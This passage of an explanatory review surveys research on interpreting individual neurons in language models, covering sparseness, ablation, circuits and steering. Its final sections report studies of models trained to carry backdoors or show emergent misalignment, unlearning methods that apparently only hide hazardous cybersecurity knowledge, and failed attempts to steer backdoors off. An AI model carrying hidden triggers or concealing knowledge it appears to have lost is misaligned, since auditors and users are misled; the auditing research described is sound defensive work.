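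But the loss is an average, so it can rise only slightly even when the model fails badly on a few tokens. In the example, a rise of 0.058 could come from an equal change at every token, or from a rise of 5.8 at one token in a hundred, which would make the correct answer there about 330 times less likely. If those tokens came from unusual tasks, the weak activations would matter a great deal for the behaviour that is hardest to predict.

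The researchers then sorted each neuron's strong activations into modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if similar earlier neurons cause them and they affect later neurons in similar ways, even if the texts that trigger them look unrelated. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode whose effects far outweighed the rest. Some neurons were truly polysemantic, and one "Colorado" neuron had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

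### Three tests of a description

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a second language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. Guessing would be right half the time if there were equal numbers of each. Random text is an easy contrast because most of it has nothing to do with ships, let alone the *Titanic*. Passages about other ships would better test whether a description is too broad.

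A score of 95 per cent would also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about active and inactive passages alike. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones but also 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its selections would be right.

Simulation is harder. The researchers ablated the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had estimated, token by token, from the description. The score is the share of the damage that these estimates repaired:

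recovery = (loss with neuron ablated − loss with simulated neuron) / (largest reduction possible in the test)

The descriptions scored 0.73 on a scale from 0, for a description that gives no help, to 1, for one that does as well as the test allows. This is better evidence than a correlation between real and predicted activations, because an error counts only to the extent that it affects the model's predictions. However, the result applies only to strong activations and to one neuron at a time. The model might still fail if simulated values replaced all its neurons at once, because the errors could add up.

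In the third test, a language model used the description to write new text that would activate the neuron. The new passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which a vague summary of known examples would be unlikely to achieve. Passing this test shows that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the description may be incomplete. If a neuron responds to two kinds of text, a description of only one can still pass.

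### Reading what a neuron adds

The "John" neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, noticed the connection because they looked at the neuron's output vector. Their example shows why it can help to start with a neuron's output rather than the text that activates it.

An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so reading it requires a translation into words. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

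1. At one layer and one token position, calculate how a tiny change in each entry of the running state would change each entry of the final running state, at that position and at later ones. The resulting table of numbers is called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer, and removes effects that are peculiar to a single prompt.
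3. Multiply the vector by J, and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final running state into a score for every token.

With two entries instead of thousands, suppose that a neuron's output vector is (2, −1) and that J has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 1). The final state then changes by

(0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × −1, 0 × 2 + 1 × −1) = (0.8, −1)

If the model scores "John" with weights (1, −0.5) and "Mary" with (−0.5, 1), then "John" gains 1.3 and "Mary" loses 1.4. When the neuron's activation is negative, the neuron subtracts the vector, which lowers the score for "John" and raises the score for "Mary". The real "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so reading its output vector without reversing the sign would give the words it suppresses.

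The J-lens has limits that affect every result based on it. It covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, though the team has developed extensions for longer phrases. Its readouts are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of a model's layers. It also gives an average effect, which may differ from what a neuron does in a particular context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster of similar activations and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

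The lens also misses some of what the model represents. The Anthropic team found that most of the model's representations, including much of its routine processing, lie outside the set of concepts it is ready to put into words. A neuron that tracks grammar or line length might work well and still have no clear readout.

### Mixed concepts, layers and facts

Shone and Dunlap used the lens to re-examine three reasons for giving up on single-neuron explanations, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

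The first reason to doubt that neurons can be read was that a neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. But a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled in the audit. Many neurons that look mixed when judged by their inputs therefore have a single effect, as the "John" neuron does. The model's design makes this somewhat less surprising, because a neuron has only one output vector and can change only its size and sign. Training could still have produced vectors that promote "John" and "algebra" together, but the audit suggests that such vectors are rare.

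An investigator can know what a neuron adds without knowing when it will add it. The description "adds *John*" correctly suggests that the neuron will be active when the name is a likely continuation, but there are many such contexts, and other neurons may handle most of them. Predicting the neuron's activity still requires a description of its inputs, which are hard to describe because they cover unrelated topics.

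The second reason was that each layer might represent a concept differently. An output vector that meant "John" in layer 28 would then mean something else in layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer. Shone and Dunlap found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is in slight tension with the lens they used, which has a separate matrix for each layer because an older method that assumed shared coordinates gave unreadable results in early layers. Both findings can be true if the meaning shifts slowly and the early layers are the main exception.

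The third reason was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For John the Ripper, they might include neurons for passwords, hacking and the name itself. Such a fact is still readable because a researcher can make sense of most of the neurons involved.

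### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparseness in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that would keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

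In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
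| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These dense models are much less sparse than the one Goodfire chose. Even Goodfire's model looks less sparse when you count its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and had to keep 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in loss.

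The router may also make neurons in a mixture of experts look more selective than they are. If a router sent only medical text to one expert, any active neuron in that expert would seem to respond only to medicine, even if it would also have responded to cookery. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

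These measurements don't show what the neurons mean. A network could use 286,000 readable neurons for each token, and Cammarata's account predicts that a larger model will divide broad jobs among more specialised neurons. But the numbers do rule out a short, complete explanation. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 600 eight-hour days, or more than a year and a half without a day off, to study the neurons used for a single token, and that leaves out the connections between them. Explaining one chosen behaviour may require far fewer neurons. As of late November, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate directly.

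### Weak activations and rare inputs

Another reply concerns the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted to understand language models largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, and descriptions that work on familiar text may not help them do so. The post proposes testing neurons on nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, companies' instructions to their models, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

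The "Colorado" neuron might have seemed to have only one function if the collection had contained no weather reports. If a neuron's second function appears once in a million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A collection of 10 billion tokens would contain about 10,000 cases, but an investigator who read only the strongest activations could still overlook them if the more common function activated the neuron more strongly.

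*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives a reason to look at weaker activations as well. It reports that even neurons that are very important for one concept respond to others, and that each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. A neuron might activate at about 8 for one concept and about 3 for another. An investigator who kept only the highest values would see the first concept and conclude that the neuron responded to nothing else.

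Tigges and colleagues can answer that removing weak activations does little harm on average, so the second concept probably affects the model less. That is a good answer when explaining ordinary predictions, but it is less helpful when looking for a rare behaviour, because both the average loss and the strongest examples mainly reflect common text.

The number of jobs a neuron has also depends on how a job is defined. The "John" neuron has at least two jobs if they are defined by its inputs, but only one if they are defined by its output. Cammarata counts a group of related topics as a single job, while Tigges and colleagues ask whether the same parts of the network are involved. Each definition is reasonable, but an investigator who could choose a different one for each neuron would rarely have to call a neuron polysemantic. The labelling study would be more convincing if its judges had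 to choose one definition beforehand, and if they also labelled random directions without knowing which were random.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if most neurons are readable, a model may use superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the running state but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition is much more necessary in the running state because many neurons share few entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 458,752 neurons add their output to a state with only 4,096 entries.

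Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and reading one typically picks up about 1/64 of the other. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is typically about √100/64, or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 active features, it rises to about 0.5. A model that also computed in superposition would add new noise at every layer, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Further evidence is that a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler components produced fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

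Research on transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP block's output as a sum of features, offers some support for reading individual neurons. Across 13 transcoders trained on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that nearly half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. These features had much the same input and output directions as a neuron and were active at the same times. The other features did not match the way the block's output responds to small changes in its input, so they are unlikely to be components that the block itself uses. But many of them represented recognisable concepts that no single neuron did, so a researcher who read only the neurons would have to reconstruct those concepts from combinations of neurons.

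## What do switching off and isolating neurons show?

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still make little difference to what a network does. Researchers can test its contribution by switching it off to see what the network can no longer do, or by switching off everything else to see what the network can still do. The first large studies used image classifiers, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

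### Selective units and average accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that are easiest to label are also the ones a network needs. They scored each unit for class selectivity:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for all other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average activation of 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (the correlation was 0.095). In one that classified small photographs, removing more selective units tended to do less harm (the correlation was −0.428), though this pattern appeared mainly in the early layers. They concluded that studying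 highly selective units could be misleading, and that such units might even make a network worse.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

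Both results can hold because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Suppose removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in two of 100 classes, while removing an unselective unit lowers it by one point in every class. Average accuracy falls by 0.4 points in the first case and by 1 point in the second, so the selective unit looks less important. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy in the worst-affected class more.

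The largest of 365 changes will be fairly big by chance alone, so they repeated the test with random directions, made by rotating the units' axes. Removing a single unit still damaged particular classes more than removing a random direction did. But few classes depended on one unit. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found a mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for particular ones and some for none.

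Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impaired them. This is good evidence that selectivity isn't essential to recognising images, but a network that could have learned to do so without a bed unit may still depend on the one it has. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure, because a wheel unit would respond to cars, buses and bicycles, and so score low even though it is easy to name.

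### Removing a microprocessor's transistors

Even a large, specific effect may explain very little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, from the MOS 6502 family used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

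In Jonas and Kording's study of a chip running three games, removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the remaining transistors sometimes stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each transistor is part of a simple component, such as a circuit for adding two digits, that other programs may also use.

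"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that its experiment, which switched off a chip's transistors one at a time, would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers who study language models can come close to this by comparing sentences that differ in one word.

### Two tests of a circuit

Arora and colleagues used sentence pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, then tested possible circuits in two ways. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference survives when only the circuit is left working, and completeness measures how much survives when only the circuit is switched off:

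faithfulness = (circuit only − everything off) / (whole model − everything off)

completeness = (all but circuit − everything off) / (whole model − everything off)

Here "off" means the researchers fixed each unit at its average activation. If the preference is 6 in the whole model, 1 with everything off, 5.5 with only the circuit on and 1.5 with only the circuit off, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.

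Both tests are necessary because a network may have two groups of neurons that can each do the whole job. Keeping only one group would give a faithfulness of 1. But switching that group off would leave the other working, so completeness would also be 1, the worst score.

Arora and colleagues ranked units by attribution, an estimate of how much each contributed to the preference, and added them to the circuit in that order. About 200 neurons in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, with a neuron counted separately for each word position where it mattered. The circuits matched sparse-autoencoder circuits in size only with a better attribution method than earlier studies had used.

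Even with the older method, circuits found in the hidden neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than those found in the blocks' outputs. The reason is easiest to see if one neuron produced the whole effect. In the activations, the circuit would be a single unit. But the neuron's output vector has 4,096 entries, so in the output its contribution would be spread over thousands of coordinates and mixed with those of other neurons. The activations' attribution scores also had more extreme values, as expected of a privileged basis, so a few high-scoring units accounted for more of the effect.

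Some neurons in a larger agreement circuit had clear grammatical roles. One responded to plural nouns in several languages, although its automated description was "words indicating qualities or categories". The connections were harder to list than the neurons, and the best method needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't mention Texas, so a model that works out the answer in steps should represent Texas before it reaches the answer.

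Attribution picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons supplied the intermediate step. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

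Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, but some neurons don't fit the label of their group. One "Dallas" neuron responded mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responded to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons were also chosen because their descriptions made sense, so the explanation leaves out 234 others with high attribution scores.

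### Eighteen neurons and an attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. In "The key to the cabinet is", the verb must agree with "key", not the nearer noun. Ten neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, and are most active for plurals. One attention head moves this information to the end of the phrase, where eight neurons affect the choice of verb, though some of them push against the correct one.

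The model's average preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probabilities, was 3.48. Fixing the circuit at its average activity reduced this to 0.76, a loss of 78 per cent. The researchers then gave the circuit the activity it would have had for the other version of the subject, such as "keys" instead of "key". The preference fell to −2.29, which is 83 per cent of the way to a complete reversal (−3.48). The circuit also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73 and 82 per cent.

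Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons are not directly comparable with Arora and colleagues' 200, because the models differ and the standard for the 18 was lower. Yao and colleagues describe only one route through the model and say that another attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. They assembled the circuit partly by hand and dropped three of their 21 candidate neurons because removing them made little difference. Such pruning shortens the list but also leaves out any neurons that act as backups.

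The circuit kept changing after the model had learned the task. Pythia-1B got 99 per cent of sentence pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 95 per cent at the end. Meanwhile, the circuit shrank and a different attention head became the main route for information. Many neurons stayed important but began to send their information through the new head. An account of the neurons that was correct at one point in training could therefore be wrong later, even if the model's answers had hardly changed.

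### Adding months as if they were numbers

Other groups of neurons work on several tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and a later stage turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and might have moved six places around it.

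Copying the part of the activity that held the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction often produced 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The model often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month, so some of its errors came from converting the sum into a month.

Much of the addition depends on 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found them by looking for neurons whose output vectors pointed towards the part of the activity that held the sum. The neurons they found for hours, months and weekdays were all among the 28, except for one neuron for hours. Setting the 28 to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent, mostly because of errors when both numbers were large.

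The neurons form clusters that track the sum in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. In the cycle of 10, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 share the same position, 72 degrees around a circle. Each neuron in that cluster contributes an arrow in the plane of the circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer's position. This resembles the population vector for reaching in motor cortex. The other cycles distinguish 22 from 2 and 12, and make the answer more precise. Removing just the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers.

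Many of the neurons also use their gates. One has a strong gate reading when the hour is a multiple of five, and its input reading responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The product of the two readings depends on the combination of the hour and the number of hours to add, as in the conjunctive cell that solves the exclusive-or problem.

Each of these neurons can be described on its own, but no single description is enough to work out the sum. Someone who knew that one neuron was active for 6 and 16 would still need to know how the others affected the output. The mechanism therefore uses only a small share of the neurons, but their combined output determines the answer.

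### A search for neuron communities

All of these circuits began with a task that a researcher had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups without choosing the tasks first. They applied the following method to Llama-3.1-8B:

1. For each of 10 million prompts, find the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution for the next token.
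2. Link pairs of neurons that appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into communities, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on another 10 million prompts.

A community of neurons passed the test on a prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if the prediction largely survived when only the community and a few constantly active neurons were left working in the same layers. Removing all the ordinary neurons in those layers also had to change the prediction. Otherwise, the layers might not matter for that prompt, and any group of neurons would seem to be enough to preserve the prediction.

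The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the intervention. Shilov and colleagues counted a prediction as surviving if the divergence was at most 0.2, and as substantially changed if it was at least 0.7. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82 per cent, and 0.7 means that it fell to about 50 per cent.

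One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four other neurons that are constantly active, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers produced a median of 0.053.

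Communities passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with about 3 per cent when neurons were randomly shuffled among the communities. The groupings therefore matter, but because some shuffled groups also passed, a group can pass without being a meaningful unit, perhaps because it happens to contain one important neuron. The share of prompts falls to 3.3 per cent if a single community has to account for at least twelve layers.

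The search also favours simple, frequent behaviour. Of the prompts covered by communities that the researchers classified, about 31 per cent involved completing common phrases, and only 2.9 per cent involved retrieving information or calculating. But the search considered only the last token of each prompt, so it could miss groups that work across several positions. The 10.3 per cent figure therefore does not show that those prompts are fully explained, nor does it set an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can explain.

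### When any one neuron can be lost

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts, with the other ordinary neurons in those layers switched off:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
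| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron has almost no effect because the others can replace it. Yet the layer 14 neuron produces most of the behaviour when it is the only one left. A researcher who only removed neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

By contrast, in a community of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from removing a single neuron is therefore good evidence that the network relies on it in that situation, but a small effect is weak evidence that the neuron does nothing. The same applies to silencing a single concept cell.

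Testing every combination of neurons soon becomes impossible. Six neurons have 64 combinations, 28 have about 268 million, and 200 have more than 10⁶⁰. Researchers have to rely on shortcuts, such as removing neurons one at a time in order of importance. Different orders may produce different circuits that work equally well, so there may be no single correct list of the neurons responsible.

Redundancy doesn't by itself favour population-level explanations. If each of the six neurons promotes words that begin with vowels, we can describe each one clearly and add that a few of them are enough. But Shilov and colleagues expect, though they haven't yet tested it, that some communities repeatedly push activity along one or two shared directions in successive layers. If the "an" neurons work this way, naming the direction would be a shorter explanation than describing six neurons, and would show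 why one can replace another.

### What else changes when a neuron is switched off

The results also depend on how a unit is switched off. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average did more damage than setting it to zero, possibly because a unit that is usually inactive rarely takes its average value. Arora and colleagues found small circuits among the hidden neurons with both methods, which makes that result more convincing.

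Removing neurons also changes how the remaining ones behave. Removing only the six "an" neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, but removing nearly all the neurons in the same six layers caused a median divergence of only 3.15. Without the six, the other neurons seem to have pushed the model towards wrong answers. The damage from an ablation therefore doesn't simply measure how much the removed neurons normally contribute.

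Isolating neurons has the opposite weakness, because it usually leaves much of the network working. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, they left the other 31 layers intact. Those layers still had to read the numbers, bring them together and turn the sum into an answer. The experiment shows that the 28 neurons can do most of layer 18's part in addition, but it doesn't show that they can add by themselves.

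Increasing or reversing activity can show that a network responds to a signal, but the size of the change matters. To change the model's answers about months and hours, Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals for the new sum ten times as strong as the originals. They suggest that these signals alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

The attribution scores used to choose neurons can mislead in a similar way to single ablations. Many estimate a neuron's effect from a very small change in its activity. If other neurons already determine the prediction, such a change may have almost no effect, so a backup neuron can get a low score and be left out of the tests that would reveal its role.

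## Which units are more useful for detecting and changing behaviour?

An engineer may be able to detect or prevent a model's harmful replies without knowing the whole circuit behind them. Detection requires only a signal that reliably accompanies such replies, and prevention requires only a change in activity that reliably stops them. Detection and steering (changing a model's activity to change what it writes) therefore provide a separate test of neurons and directions. The results are also hard to dispute because anyone can count errors such as false alarms.

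### Neurons, learned features and fitted directions

The simplest tool is a single neuron. To detect text about weapons, a researcher can find a neuron whose description matches and use its activation as the score. To steer the model, the researcher adds the neuron's output vector to the running state. A sparse-autoencoder feature works in much the same way: its strength is the score, and its dictionary direction is the vector to add. Training the autoencoder requires a lot of text but no labels.

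Fitting a direction requires labelled examples. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation vector for harmless text from the average for harmful text. If the harmless average is (1, 2) and the harmful average is (3, 2), the direction is (2, 0). Another way is to train a probe, which learns the weights that best separate the two groups.

A direction fitted to a task has an advantage on that task, because researchers have to choose neurons and features from an existing list. But before fitting a direction, they have to think of a behaviour and collect examples of it.

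### Choosing neurons without labels

In their second piece from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions, and the words their outputs promoted according to the J-lens.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods.

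The difference probably arises because a detector has to recognise harmful text in all its forms, while steering can succeed with one vector that pushes the model the right way. A classifier can add up weak evidence from thousands of activity values, but a neuron supplies only one. An engineer with good labelled examples should therefore still train a classifier for detection, though neurons could help with a kind of harm that nobody has labelled yet.

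The activations of a group of neurons can also help predict harmful output. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used "safety neurons" to predict whether a reply would contain harmful content before the model had written it. Many of these neurons were also important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different patterns of activity. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern for helpfulness made the models less safe, and activating them in the pattern for safety made the models less helpful. Knowing which neurons matter for safety is therefore not enough to make a model safer, because the effect depends on their pattern of activity.

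### Finding what finetuning added

Finetuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model, can add behaviour that an auditor doesn't know about and so has no examples of. If the original model is available, the auditor can still compare each neuron before and after finetuning.

Shone and Dunlap tried this on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes broader misbehaviour, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison identified neurons responsible for the trained behaviour and helped an auditor discover that behaviour from the models' weights.

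The method works partly because finetuning reused functions that neurons already had, so a description of the original neuron was still informative. Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features here because neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit in both models, whereas separately trained autoencoders may produce different dictionaries even for the same model.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about cybersecurity. A model that has lost a fact gets the same low score as one that still has it but no longer outputs it. Shone and Dunlap looked at the neurons and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor, so someone might still recover it.

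### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse-autoencoder features are the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should need little training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical.

For each task, the researchers recorded the activation vectors of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of the text and trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on them. They also trained probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder features, choosing those whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

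The main test measured whether engineers would get better results with feature probes as an extra option. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of training data, they picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option slightly lowered the average score. The extra option also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were few or when one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, feature probes did not outperform ordinary ones when some labels were wrong.

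Feature probes often did worse when the test text differed from the training text. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. The score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its description was too broad, as descriptions of neurons can be.

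An earlier study had found a small advantage for features, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the ordinary probe it used for comparison was too weak. They investigated by changing what each probe could read:

| Comparison | Tasks on which features won |
|---|---|
| Both probes read only the last token | 2.2% |
| Feature probe uses each feature's highest value in the text; ordinary probe reads only the last token | 19.6% |
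| Both can combine information from the whole text | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage in the middle row disappeared once the ordinary probe could also use the whole text.

These experiments compared features with probes of the running state, so they don't show whether features are more useful than neurons. However, Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which features separated geographical facts less well than neurons did.

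The evidence on steering is more disputed. AxBench, a comparison by Wu and colleagues, concludes in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a Stanford page, lists a later paper whose title claims that autoencoders can outperform those baselines. Such results can depend on how much researchers tune each method.

### What features can still discover

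People who use autoencoders for discovery can reply that detecting a known property is the wrong test. An autoencoder's dictionary may contain features nobody thought to label, which a probe would miss because it is trained to find what its labels describe.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from ChatGPT writing in one collection with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. The researchers later found this flaw in the data with an ordinary probe too, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where its score was highest.

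Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its classifications differed from many of the labels in a standard grammar collection. A vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25 per cent of the labels. An ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the feature classified those sentences correctly much more often.

Features therefore kept some advantage for this kind of work. Researchers can look up ready-made descriptions of them and can use a dictionary to find several independent properties, whereas a probe gives only one direction. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly. Their results are strong evidence against using features as routine detectors, but weaker evidence that the features aren't real.

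### Why detection, control and explanation come apart

A signal that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported a possible case in *Ghost Hunt* in November 2026, when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Earlier work at Anthropic had detected such behaviour with a probe built from six questions, so they built a direction from the same questions and pushed the models' activity along it. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

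Even when a signal does cause the behaviour, the best direction for detecting the signal may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one entry of the running state equals a backdoor signal plus the formality of the text, and another equals formality alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first isolates the signal, so the ideal detector has weights of (1, −1). But subtracting (1, −1) from the state lowers the signal by 2 and raises formality by 1. Changing only the signal requires changing only the first entry.

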